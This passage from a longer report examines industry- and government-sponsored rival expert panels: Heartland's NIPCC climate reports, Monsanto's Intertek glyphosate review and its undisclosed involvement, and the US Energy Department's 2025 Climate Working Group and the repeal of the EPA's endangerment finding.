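Singer's organisation had published critical responses to the IPCC's first three assessments before it convened the panel, which made the panel an unlikely source of an impartial second opinion. Singer and Heartland were also inconsistent about peer review. Singer warned policymakers not to treat peer-reviewed papers as authoritative, while Heartland advertised the panel's thousands of citations of peer-reviewed work.

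### Who paid

Singer wrote in 2008 that nobody had provided or promised money in return for the first report. Later editions had a budget. In February 2012, someone using the name "Heartland Insider" sent internal Heartland documents to several websites. *Undermining the IPCC, keeping opposing voices out, dissuading the teaching of science* (Hunt, 2012) reports that the documents showed Heartland was paying a team of scientists $300,000 a year to work on *Climate Change Reconsidered*.

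Heartland said that one of the documents, a two-page strategy memo, was fake. The memo contained the most damaging statement about the panel, that Heartland sponsored it to "undermine" the IPCC's reports. Hunt accepted Heartland's denial and apologised for attributing the memo to the institute. The $300,000 figure came from a different document.

The documents also showed that one anonymous donor had given Heartland $8.6 million for climate work between 2007 and 2011. Fossil fuel companies are known to have given much less. DeSmog's *The Heartland Institute*, a profile by a site that campaigns against climate denial, lists at least $676,500 from ExxonMobil since 1998, nearly 40% of it specifically for climate projects. ExxonMobil appears to have stopped giving by about 2007, before the panel published anything. Murray Energy, a coal company, gave $130,000, which became public only when the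 company went bankrupt in 2019.

Foundations connected to the Koch family, whose company refines oil, gave Heartland $55,000 between 1997 and 2011. The Charles Koch Foundation said the $25,000 it gave in 2011 was for health care research. Heartland also received at least $21 million through Donors Capital Fund, which lets people give anonymously. The anonymous climate donor may have used the fund, so the $21 million could include money from that donor.

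The term "industry-sponsored" therefore fits the NIPCC only loosely. Its sponsor was a think tank that opposed regulation on principle, and most of the known money came through foundations or from individuals. Some of those individuals may have made their fortunes in coal or oil, but the public can't check because Heartland no longer names its donors. Heartland said it stopped because critics used the names to accuse it of taking positions for pay.

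Heartland's relationship with the tobacco industry was more direct. It worked with Philip Morris in the 1990s to question the evidence on second-hand smoke, and one critic estimated that it received roughly $395,000 from the company. Roy Marden, a Philip Morris manager, sat on Heartland's board from 1996 to 2008. In a fundraising letter to the company, Bast wrote that "Heartland does many things that benefit Philip Morris's bottom line". In a 1998 article, he claimed that moderate smoking did not raise the risk of lung cancer. This history shows that Heartland had previously offered a company help in a scientific dispute and asked for money in return, but it does not show that the NIPCC was wrong about the climate.

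### The Chinese translation

On 12 June 2013 Heartland announced that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had translated and published two volumes of the panel's work and would present them in Beijing. It said the event put "enormous scientific heft" behind doubts about catastrophic man-made warming, and Bast called it a historic moment in the global debate.

The academy's Information Center for Global Change Studies, which had organised the translation, replied two days later that the claim of endorsement was "completely false" (statement reproduced in full in HotWhopper, 2013). It said that a group of translators had done the work unofficially so that Chinese scientists could discuss different views. The translators had explained this in a note in the book, it said, and Heartland had known it before they began. The centre demanded that Heartland withdraw the announcement and apologise.

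Heartland then agreed that the academy did not endorse the books and apologised to "those who may have been confused by these news reports", according to *Ethics Lost in Translation* on Shaping Tomorrow's World. In the history in its 2014 summary, the NIPCC still wrote that a division of the academy had translated and published its reports, but did not mention the disclaimer.

The episode suggests what the panel lacked. It already had long reports and a list of professors, but an endorsement from a national academy would have given it some of the institutional authority that the IPCC gets from governments. China's official position did not move. A Chinese scientist, Qin Dahe, co-chaired the IPCC group that wrote the 2013 volume, and the official media reported its conclusion on human influence without reservation, according to NRDC's *What is China's Reaction to the New IPCC Climate Change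 Report?*

### The booklet for teachers

In 2015 Craig Idso, Carter and Singer wrote a short book, *Why Scientists Disagree About Global Warming*, under the panel's name. Between March and June 2017 Heartland mailed about 300,000 unsolicited copies of the second edition to science teachers at American schools and colleges.

Climate Feedback, which asks scientists to check claims about the climate, sent the booklet's key findings to researchers who publish in the relevant fields. The researchers judged almost all the claims they examined incorrect, misleading or illogical, and Climate Feedback gave the booklet an "F".

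One claim in the booklet could mislead a teacher without specialist knowledge. The booklet says that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would "likely" cause 0.3°C to 1.1°C of warming "in the absence of other forcings and feedbacks". A feedback is a consequence of warming that increases or reduces it. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Calculating the warming without feedbacks is legitimate, although a reviewer from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put the answer higher, at 1.2°C to 1.3°C. But the real climate has feedbacks, and the IPCC's range with them included was 1.5°C to 4.5°C. A teacher who missed the qualification would come away with a figure far below the IPCC's estimate.

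The authors added that almost half of this warming must already have happened. The same reviewer explained that the oceans heat up slowly, so temperatures lag behind the gas that causes them to rise.

Climate Feedback chose the reviewers, and active climate researchers overwhelmingly accept the IPCC's main conclusions, so the reviewers' verdict was predictable. Readers can still check their explanations against published work. The mailing reached far more people outside Heartland's usual audience than the panel's long reports could have. No one knows how many teachers read the booklet or used it in class.

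### Sympathetic readers and decision makers

Much of the favourable coverage came from conservative outlets. A Washington Examiner columnist welcomed the 2013 volume as a corrective to the UN, and WORLD's *A second opinion on global warming* presented it largely as Singer would have wanted. In 2018 the Tulsa Beacon called the *Fossil Fuels* summary more realistic than the IPCC's report. According to Theel's (2014) article for the liberal monitoring group Media Matters, *Heartland Institute's Smoke And Mirrors Attempt To Debunk Consensus Science*, Fox News hosted Bast on two programmes in 2014 and suggested that the NIPCC had "debunked" the IPCC. Bast told viewers that they could no longer trust the most prestigious journals. *Nature*, one of those journals, had written in 2011 that many sceptics reviewed studies "not as scientists but as attorneys".

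Heartland claimed a much larger effect, telling donors that its books, videos and conferences had changed the debate and led to the defeat of "cap and trade", the policy in the Waxman-Markey bill. The 2009 report came out in the same month that the House passed the bill. But Heartland's claim does not separate the panel's effect from the lobbying and political setbacks that also hurt the bill, or even from the effect of its own conferences.

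The best record of an official response comes from the EPA. In 2009 the agency was deciding whether greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, a finding that would oblige it to regulate emissions from cars. In at least 11 submissions, commenters urged it to rely on *Climate Change Reconsidered* instead of the IPCC and US government assessments.

The EPA replied that the report "lacks the rigorous procedures and transparency required" for such a decision. It noted that the panel described two co-authors and 35 contributors and reviewers, but apparently had no procedure for choosing authors and gave no evidence of an open review. Despite these objections, EPA staff read the report and its references and answered the scientific arguments in other volumes of their response. They gave less weight to material that had not been peer-reviewed, but addressed the main findings of peer-reviewed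 studies that the official assessments had left out. They concluded that nothing in the comments significantly changed their understanding of the science, and the agency issued its finding in December 2009.

The NIPCC had reached a decision maker, and government scientists had to spend time answering it, but it did not change the decision. In its flyer *One page summary of CCR II* (2014), the panel declared the EPA's finding "now falsified", but the finding remained in force for more than a decade.

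Other people have also used the reports in official proceedings. The 2014 summary on biological impacts is an exhibit in the files of Missouri's utility regulator. The physicists Richard Lindzen, William Happer and Steven Koonin cited the full volume in a submission to the Court of Appeal in The Hague, as a source for the statement that more carbon dioxide usually makes plants grow faster. Thousands of experiments support that statement, and a judge could accept it without accepting the panel's main conclusion about what is warming the planet.

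## Monsanto's expert panel on glyphosate

In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The EPA had concluded in 2013 that glyphosate posed no cancer risk, and it maintained that view. The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union, found in November 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. Monsanto's panel therefore disputed IARC's assessment but agreed with several other official ones, unlike the tobacco and climate panels.

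### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and risk is the likelihood that it will do so at the exposures people have. IARC assesses hazard, and it groups substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer rather than by how dangerous they are. Processed meat is in the same group as tobacco, although it causes far fewer cancers. Regulators have to consider risk because they decide how much of a chemical people may safely use or eat.

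Monsanto's panel estimated that the public takes in at most 0.001 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day, less than a thousandth of the EPA's limit. That is reassuring if glyphosate has a safe dose. But if it causes cancer by damaging DNA, regulators would usually assume that even small doses carry some risk, so both sides paid close attention to whether it damages DNA.

The distinction explains only part of the disagreement. The European authority also considered hazard, and the panel attributed its dispute with IARC to different data and different readings of the same data. IARC uses only published or publicly available studies, while regulators also had unpublished tests from manufacturers. IARC also considered commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while the European authority mainly assessed pure glyphosate.

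### The panel and its findings

Monsanto commissioned the consultancy Intertek to assemble the panel. Fifteen experts and an Intertek executive, Ashley Roberts, met in Mississauga, Canada, on 27 and 28 August 2015. They divided the work as IARC had. One expert covered human exposure, and separate groups of five covered cancer in animals, damage to genes, and studies of people. The pathologist Gary Williams of New York Medical College served in two groups.

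In September 2016, *Critical Reviews in Toxicology* published a paper from each group and an overview in a supplement titled "An Independent Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Glyphosate". The overview, *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (Williams, Aardema et al., 2016), concluded that the evidence did not support IARC's classification and that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to humans.

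Some of the panel's arguments were strong. Much of the human evidence came from studies that asked people with and without non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, which pesticides they had used. Patients may search their memories harder than healthy people do, and in many of these studies almost every pesticide appeared to raise the risk. The panel gave most weight to a study that had asked more than 50,000 farmers and other pesticide users about their exposure before following their health, and had found no link. A 2018 update also found no overall link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but a 2019 analysis that pooled the update with studies comparing patients and healthy people found a 41% higher risk among the most heavily exposed.

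The panel also argued that the tumours in rats and mice were inconsistent between studies and often did not increase with the dose. It said that with so many experiments, some differences would arise by chance, and cited estimates that a standard set of animal tests gives a false alarm 7% to 10% of the time. *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment*, a critical review, counts seven studies out of twelve with more tumours and argues that European rules required only two. At the rate the panel cited, twelve studies would produce about one false alarm. The comparison is rough because the two counts may rest on different statistical tests, but chance alone does not seem to explain all seven.

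### What the authors declared

The sixteen panelists disclosed from the start that Monsanto had paid for the review and that ten of them had previously worked for the company as consultants or employees. Their claim to independence depended on Intertek acting as an intermediary. They declared that Monsanto had not contacted them directly and that none of its employees had reviewed the manuscripts before submission.

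Lawyers for people with cancer suing Monsanto obtained emails that contradicted both statements. Many of the emails were to or from William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist. In February 2015, before IARC met, he suggested involving outside experts only in the disputed areas of a planned paper and having Monsanto "ghost-write" other sections. This proposal does not prove that anyone wrote the 2016 papers that way.

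His later emails are more direct evidence. On the second day of the panel's meeting, Heydens (2015) sent colleagues his "1st shot at starting the Manuscript for the Panel report". He had already listed the authors. He said he wanted to show that IARC was "in stark contrast to EVERYBODY else", and the phrase "stark contrast" remained in the published introduction, along with much of his history of earlier assessments, including a long passage on kidney tumours in mice. The overview's description of how the panel prepared for its meeting also closely matches his draft. However, he left the results sections blank, so the draft does not show that he wrote the panel's scientific findings.

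In February 2016, John Acquavella, an epidemiologist on the panel and a former Monsanto employee, told Roberts that his group would not sign an overview containing "inflammatory comments about IARC". Roberts forwarded the message to Monsanto. Heydens (2016) replied that he had gone through the whole document, marked what should stay and what could go, and done "a little editing". The exchange shows that panelists were willing to object, but that Intertek took their objections to the sponsor.

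A month later Roberts sent Heydens the declaration of interest for approval. The draft included a statement that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts (emails in Roberts 2016). Heydens asked for changes to other parts of the draft but not to that statement, although he had edited the overview himself.

| What the authors first declared | What the emails and invoices show | The 2018 correction |
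|---|---|---|
| Monsanto did not contact the panelists directly | Acquavella billed Monsanto $20,700 for panel work in August 2015 | Monsanto paid Acquavella and another panelist, Larry Kier, under existing contracts |
| No Monsanto employee reviewed the manuscripts before submission | Heydens marked up a draft of the overview | Heydens reviewed a preliminary draft and the final manuscript, and suggested wording |
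| The acknowledgements did not mention Heydens | Heydens drafted an introduction during the panel's meeting | Heydens provided "a regulatory history overview" |

The invoice appears in Wisner Baum's *Monsanto Papers*, an index that a law firm for the plaintiffs compiled.

Monsanto and Acquavella disputed the charge of ghostwriting. Critics often quote a November 2015 email in which Acquavella told the company, "I can't be part of deceptive authorship". He was objecting to a plan to leave him off a presentation's author list, apparently because he had once worked for Monsanto. GMWatch's *Monsanto emails raise issue of influencing research on Roundup weedkiller* reproduces a newspaper report in which the company called this "a complete misunderstanding" that had been "worked out". Genetic Literacy Project's *Monsanto glyphosate case* (2017) reports Acquavella's statement that "there was no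 ghostwriting" and that his comments concerned an early draft. The published papers name him as an author, which supports his account of the email but doesn't explain Heydens's undisclosed work on the overview.

### The journal's corrections

In 2017 the journal received two requests to retract the papers. Its editor, Roger McClellan, and its publisher, Taylor & Francis, opened an investigation. McClellan called the declarations of interest "the linch pin" and listed retraction as one possible outcome. Twenty-seven outside reviewers had read the glyphosate papers, but in May 2017 the managing editor noted, while looking into an unrelated article, that the journal's reviewers tended to come from industry or consultancy. He proposed recruiting at least two reviewers from other backgrounds for each manuscript.

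McClellan and the publisher decided not to retract the papers. Between September and November 2018 they published corrections to all five and an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers. In the final notice on *An Independent Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Glyphosate*, they wrote that the original declarations "did not fully represent the involvement of Monsanto or its employees or contractors" and that they had not received an adequate explanation. The authors apologised for errors and omissions, but maintained that Heydens had not commented on their opinions and that the conclusions were theirs alone.

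That may be true, and the panel's scientific conclusion may also be right, but the original declarations were still inaccurate. The corrections changed nothing in the animal experiments or the studies of farmers, which other scientists could examine for themselves, but they did change how much weight a reader should give to the panel's agreement with the regulators. When fifteen independent experts reach the same answer as the EPA, that is some additional reason to believe it, but it is a weaker reason if the sponsor drafted their introduction and decided which criticisms of IARC to keep.

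The panel's conclusion also fits a pattern seen in reviews of second-hand smoke. *Facts and Fallacies in the Debate on Glyphosate Toxicity* (Mesnage and Antoniou, 2017) found that reviewers with industry ties judged glyphosate safe below legal limits, while independent academics reported harm.

### The retraction of the 2000 review

In his February 2015 email, Heydens also wrote that Monsanto had handled an earlier paper by having experts "just edit & sign their names". The paper was a review of Roundup's safety that Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* in 2000. Williams also served on the 2015 panel, and Munro worked for Cantox, the firm that became Intertek. The review acknowledged Monsanto's scientific support but named none of its employees as authors. The panel cited it as one of the earlier assessments that contradicted IARC.

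When the email became public in 2017, Williams's college made a quick inquiry and announced that it had found "no evidence" of ghostwriting, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Monsanto's Four Tactics for Undermining Glyphosate Science Review* recounts. The journal retracted the paper only on 28 November 2025, after researchers including the historian Naomi Oreskes published a study of it and filed a complaint.

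Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, gave several grounds for the retraction. The authors had based their conclusions about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and had left out other long-term studies from the time, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. Monsanto employees also appeared to have written parts of the text without credit. Nestle (2026) lists two further grounds: Monsanto may have paid the authors without their disclosing it, and it was unclear how far the company had shaped their conclusions.

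Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that thousands of other studies supported glyphosate's safety and that regulators worldwide agreed. The EPA similarly told The New Lede that it had considered more than 6,000 studies and would not rely on the retracted paper in its next assessment (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025).

In July 2026 more than 60 scientists called for the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argued that later reviewers had seen the studies missing from the 2000 paper and still reached similar conclusions. This is a reasonable argument that the missing studies would not have changed the paper's conclusions, but it doesn't address who wrote the paper.

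The later reviews they cited included the 2016 report of Monsanto's panel. Williams was the lead author of both papers. Three of the panelists signed the editorial, as did McClellan, who had edited the journal that published the panel's report. The regulators' assessments are better support because they did not depend on the same small group.

### Regulators

The panel is unlikely to have had much effect on the main regulatory decisions, because most came before its papers. The EPA first classified glyphosate as non-carcinogenic in 1991. The European authority reached its conclusion a month before the panel presented its findings at a conference in December 2015. The EPA released its next evaluation about two weeks before the papers appeared. Both agencies also had their own reviewers and access to the unpublished tests that IARC had not used.

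But those tests came from manufacturers, and industry had other ways to reach regulators. The German agency that prepared the European assessment found the number of industry papers overwhelming. According to *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment*, the agency adapted a literature review by the manufacturers' Glyphosate Task Force instead of writing its own. The European authority also let industry representatives see its evaluation in advance, but said their changes were normally limited to correcting factual errors and typos.

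A US EPA memo that *Mother Jones* obtained suggests that ghostwriting affected the agency's evidence more than the panel did. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026) reports that the EPA had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto had ghostwritten an influential 2013 paper on glyphosate's safety, but kept relying on it and did not tell the public. The agency may have reached the same conclusion without the paper. Separately, a federal appeals court in 2022 set aside the EPA's finding that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, ruling that the agency had not adequately supported it.

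### Juries and the Supreme Court

Monsanto's expert witnesses relied on the panel's analysis, according to Wisner Baum. Plaintiffs used the emails, including Heydens's message about editing the overview, which was an exhibit in the first Roundup trial. Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, brought that case. In August 2018, before the journal had published its corrections, the jury awarded him $289 million, including $250 million in punitive damages. Courts later cut the total to about $20.5 million.

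The verdict does not show how much the ghostwriting mattered, because the jurors heard a great deal of other evidence. The next trial, Edwin Hardeman's, is more informative because the judge had the jury decide first whether Roundup had caused his cancer, and kept most of the evidence about Monsanto's conduct for a second phase. The jurors found for Hardeman on causation, then awarded $75 million in punitive damages after hearing about the company's behaviour. This suggests the disclosures did more to increase the punishment than to persuade jurors that Roundup was dangerous. They did not guarantee a loss, since Monsanto won a run of trials from 2021 onwards. By then Bayer had agreed to pay roughly $10 billion to settle most of the existing claims.

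The company's largest legal victory did not depend on the panel. John Durnell, a Missouri gardener, had won a verdict against Monsanto for failing to warn him that Roundup could cause cancer. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that federal pesticide law barred his claim because it would require a warning that the EPA did not (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Court decided who controls the label and did not rule on whether glyphosate causes cancer. LGWM's *Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims* predicts that the ruling will curtail tens of thousands of pending lawsuits.

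The ruling made the EPA's assessment more valuable to Bayer and a more important target for its opponents. By November 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and an ally were trying to force the agency to regulate glyphosate, and the ally cited a new study (SEJ, *RFK Jr. Ally Says New Glyphosate Study 'Backs EPA Into A Corner'*, 2026).

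## The US Energy Department's Climate Working Group, 2025–2026

The Climate Working Group was a panel of five scientists that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, convened in spring 2025. Although a government sponsored it rather than an industry, it belongs with the other rival panels because its members wrote an alternative to the existing climate assessments for use in one decision, the repeal of the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding, and some of the affected companies wanted that repeal. Court filings in the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) show that the oil refiners' trade association joined the case on the EPA's side and that the main carmakers' association opposed suspending the repeal during the case. A trade association for electric vehicle businesses, however, sued to overturn the repeal.

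Before joining the government, Wright ran Liberty Energy, a hydraulic fracturing company he founded in 2011. He does not deny that the climate is changing. When the Department of Energy (2025) released the panel's report, he said that climate change "deserves attention" but "is not the greatest threat facing humanity".

### Earlier plans for a "red team"

Officials had tried to set up something similar twice during Donald Trump's first term. In 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin, who later joined Wright's panel, proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that a "red team" of scientists should criticise an official climate assessment and a "blue team" should defend it, with a commission to moderate the exchange and hold public hearings. Scott Pruitt, who then ran the EPA, took up the idea, but the White House chief of staff, John Kelly, blocked it.

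In 2019 William Happer, a physicist on the staff of the National Security Council, promoted a panel to re-examine the government's findings on climate change and national security. Other officials objected, and the White House dropped the plan. Koonin and Happer were two of the three physicists who cited the Heartland panel's work to a Dutch court.

Koonin's plan would have given defenders of the official assessment a formal role as the blue team, but the 2025 panel had only a red team.

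### The endangerment finding

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit emissions from new vehicles if its administrator judges that those emissions add to air pollution that could reasonably be expected to harm public health or welfare. This judgment, called an endangerment finding, has two parts: that the pollution is dangerous and that the vehicles contribute to it.

In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, arguing that the Clean Air Act did not cover global climate change. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act and that the agency had to base its decision on whether they contribute to climate change, not on whether it thought regulation was wise.

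The EPA issued its finding in December 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the agency relied mainly on assessments by the IPCC, the National Research Council and the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates federal climate research. The EPA calculated that American vehicles had produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005 and about 23% of US emissions.

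Once the EPA had made the endangerment finding, it had to set standards for vehicles. A president could weaken those standards, as Trump's administration did in 2020, but could not legally leave vehicles unregulated. The EPA's rules for power plants and for oil and gas facilities had a separate legal basis but cited the same finding as scientific support. Repealing the finding would therefore remove the vehicle standards and make the other rules easier to attack.

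### How the panel did its work

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered the EPA to recommend within 30 days whether the finding should stand. On 19 February, before Wright formed his panel, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin recommended reconsidering it.

All five members had substantial careers. John Christy and Roy Spencer, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, built the first global temperature record from satellite data. Judith Curry chaired the earth sciences department at Georgia Tech for 13 years. Koonin had been BP's chief scientist and then an under secretary at the Energy Department in the Obama administration. Ross McKitrick is an environmental economist at the University of Guelph in Canada. Any of them could have served on a balanced panel, but all five were known critics of mainstream climate science or policy, and Wright appointed nobody who would argue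 the other side.

The Environmental Defense Fund, which sued the department, quotes internal emails about the panel's task in its press release *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026). On 14 April a political appointee at the department sent members the relevant parts of the Clean Air Act to help with "targeting your work". Five days later an official told them to provide an update on the science "relevant to the EPA's endangerment determination" and added that the EPA's staff wanted the document "DOE-branded". On 24 April members learned that the EPA would wait for their work and include it in its proposal.

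At the end of that month the administration dismissed the more than 400 people writing the next National Climate Assessment, the government's periodic review of climate change in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) says the dismissals came before Wright chose the panel. But the emails show that the panel was already at work two weeks before the dismissals, so Wright probably did not convene it to make up for them.

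The panel sent Wright a draft on 27 May. Duffy (2026), a climate scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, described the internal review of the draft in *Internal DOE Documents Confirm Climate Report Was Created to Justify Administration Policy*. Reviewers from the department and its laboratories had about two days, one of them a Sunday, to read the 149-page technical report. The official who ran the review told the panel that it was "partly a CYA exercise", meaning one to protect the department from blame, and that he or she expected the panel to reject most of the comments. The reviewers called passages "misleading" 29 times, and the panel left the text unchanged in 20 of those cases.

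Authors are entitled to reject criticism, and some of the 20 objections may have been wrong. But nobody outside the panel checked whether its answers were adequate. The IPCC and the National Climate Assessment both use review editors for this.

The department released *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* on 29 July 2025, the same day the EPA announced its proposal to repeal the finding. The proposal cited the panel's work 22 times, although the Department of Energy's *Notice of availability* (2025) described the report as a draft and invited public comment. The EPA was therefore relying on the text before outside scientists had seen it.

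### Sea level and crops

The panel accepted that carbon dioxide warms the climate. It concluded that the warming would probably do less economic damage than most people believe, that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good, and that American policy would have an "undetectably small" direct effect on the global climate.

More than 85 scientists reviewed the report during the 30-day comment period and submitted more than 400 pages of comments. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) summarised their criticisms, and Curry answered many of them on her blog. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science, published a separate 135-page review in September. They examined the evidence accumulated since 2009 rather than reviewing the panel's report line by line.

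On sea level, the panel wrote that American tide gauges, taken together, showed "no obvious acceleration" beyond the historical average rate. Dessler and Kopp replied that the global rate of sea-level rise had increased from about 0.08 inches a year in 1992 to 0.18 inches in 2024. They said that statistical analysis showed acceleration at many American gauges and in the combined record for the contiguous states, and that the panel had not supported its claim with a statistical test.

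Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, pointed to a new paper that tested tide gauges around the world and found no statistically significant acceleration in sea-level rise at about 95% of the suitable locations. That result is consistent with no acceleration at most of them. But winds and currents raise and lower the water from year to year, so a real acceleration may be too small to detect at one gauge and still be clear when researchers combine many. Similarly, pooling studies of second-hand smoke revealed a risk that small studies had missed. The panel's claim was about the gauges in aggregate, so tests of individual gauges do not answer the criticism of it.

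The other dispute was about how carbon dioxide affects plants. The panel wrote that extra carbon dioxide directly helps plants grow, which has made the planet greener and farms more productive. Dessler and Kopp accepted that the gas can raise crop yields when nothing else changes. But crops must also cope with the heat and evaporation that come with it. They said the evidence suggests that these effects will outweigh the benefit, leaving yields in major farming regions lower than they would have been without the extra carbon dioxide.

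The National Academies likewise found that more extreme temperatures and rainfall were already harming crops and livestock, even though better technology had increased production overall. They also concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had strengthened since 2009.

Curry replied that none of the panel's statements about plants was incorrect. She may be right about each statement, but the EPA had to judge whether greenhouse gases endanger public welfare, which depends on their net effect. The agency had also considered the benefit to plants in 2009, and thought that agriculture might gain in the near term but that the long-term effects were likely to be harmful.

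### The wider exchange

Dessler and Kopp found that nearly 11% of the report's citations were to its own authors' work, compared with an average of 2.4% in the IPCC's main 2021 volume on climate science. The share was more than a quarter in two of the report's chapters. Experts naturally cite their own work, but such a high share suggests that the panel's five members were covering a field that normally occupies hundreds of people.

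The critics agreed with the panel that the number of hurricanes reaching the American coast had shown no trend, but said it had ignored evidence that hurricanes were becoming more intense and wetter. Roger Pielke Jr., who studies disasters and climate policy, thought the panel "pretty strong" on extreme weather and emissions scenarios and its critics weak on both, but expected the balance to differ on other subjects. Curry said the critics had not changed any of the report's conclusions, but she found their comments on tornadoes useful. After scientists objected to the section on the sun, she drafted a version that left out several sentences.

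She also joked that scientists who had written more than 400 pages in 30 days could hardly complain that the panel had worked too fast. Dessler and Kopp had themselves called 30 days inadequate and said their review probably contained errors. But finding mistakes in a text takes less time than assessing a whole field, and nobody was proposing to base a regulation on the critics' review.

Koonin told The Japan Times (2025) that the response looked like "exactly the kind of discussion" he had hoped to start. It resembled in some respects the red team exercise he had proposed eight years earlier. But it had no moderator, it began after the EPA had used the draft, and the department dissolved the panel within days, before the panel issued a revised version.

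### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to prevent private groups from shaping government policy in secret. When a federal agency sets up a committee of outsiders to advise it, the committee must have a fair balance of views, meet in public and make its records available. These rules give people who disagree a chance to see the advice and object before the agency acts on it, but they don't require the advice to be correct.

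On 12 August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued the Energy Department and the EPA for breaking these rules. The government argued that the act did not apply because the panel had only met to "exchange facts or information" with an official, which the law exempts. In early September it added that there was nothing left to decide because it had disbanded the panel.

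Judge William Young of the federal district court in Massachusetts rejected the exemption on 17 September. He wrote that the report was "no mere 'review' of the literature" and that to suggest otherwise "borders on sophistry", according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote “Climate Science Report” is Not Exempt* (2025). He pointed to the report's conclusion, which he read as advice to change climate policy. However, he denied a preliminary injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm.

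The government then stopped defending the department's conduct. A Justice Department lawyer said in December that "we are not contesting the merits" (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). Young ordered the department to hand over the panel's records, and the plaintiffs published them in January 2026.

In one of the emails, a panel member hoped that the report would provide enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the EPA's original reasoning into question. The email is good evidence that the member was writing for a particular legal purpose, but it does not show that he or she disbelieved the report. The members had held similar views in public for years. The tobacco companies' files were more damaging because they showed that the companies denied evidence they privately recognised.

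According to Energy Department officials' emails, the EPA set deadlines for the panel's work and had views on whose name should appear on it. When Inside Climate News asked, the EPA denied having had any dealings with the panel (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision to Rescind EPA*), which may be literally true if those officials passed messages between the two.

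In his final judgment, on 30 January 2026, Young declared that the department had violated the act's requirements for open meetings, public records and fair balance. The panel had met in secret at least 18 times. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he found "no persuasive evidence" that it had broken the law. He also refused to bar the department from using the report or keeping it online. The department's *Climate* page continued to present the findings without mentioning the judgment.

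The ruling concerned how the department had obtained the advice, so it did not settle the scientific disputes. In the second-hand smoke case, tobacco companies had won a ruling partly on the similar ground that the EPA had excluded industry from an advisory group.

### What the EPA relied on

Two weeks after the judgment, on 12 February 2026, Zeldin and Trump announced the final repeal of the finding and of every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. In a footnote, the EPA said that "in light of concerns raised by some commenters" it was not relying on the panel's report "for any aspect of this final action".

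| Argument for repeal | Proposal, July 2025 | Final rule, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The act covers only pollution with local or regional effects | Yes | Yes |
| Emissions from new American vehicles are too small to count | Yes | Yes |
| Regulating them would be futile | Yes, drawing on the panel's draft, according to the repeal's opponents | Yes, with new modelling by the EPA |
| Climate science is too uncertain to support the finding | Yes, relying heavily on the panel's draft | Dropped |

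The EPA now described the repeal as a matter of interpreting the law and said it could not resolve "remaining scientific controversies" in this setting. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that environmentalists had warned the agency it could lose in court if it did not address the National Academies' conclusions. The EPA therefore had a practical reason to drop the scientific argument, since it then no longer had to defend the panel's report against those conclusions.

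A legal argument could also last longer than a scientific one. If the EPA had repealed the finding because the science was uncertain, a later administration could have commissioned a new review and restored it. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program points out that if the courts agree that the act does not cover climate change, a future EPA will be unable to regulate greenhouse gases under it, regardless of the evidence, unless Congress changes the law.

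The final rule still depends partly on science. In *Eliminating the Foundation*, Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) argue that the EPA cannot call vehicle emissions too small to matter without making a scientific judgment. This part of the rule resembles the panel's conclusion that American policy would have an undetectably small effect. But the EPA did not need the panel to suggest it. The agency had already argued in 2003 that standards for cars would not be an effective response to climate change. In 2007 the Supreme Court answered that American vehicles "make a meaningful contribution" to greenhouse gas concentrations "judged by any standard".

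The panel probably had little effect on whether the EPA repealed the finding. Trump had ordered the reconsideration before Wright chose the members, and one of them wrote that the lawyers seemed to think they could win "without the science". Another member had circulated an essay in April on why the administration might prefer to proceed without a scientific paper. The panel may even have delayed the proposal slightly, since the EPA agreed to wait for its draft. Its clearest contribution was a scientific case for the administration to present in July 2025, but the EPA abandoned that case less than seven months later.

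### The case in the appeals court

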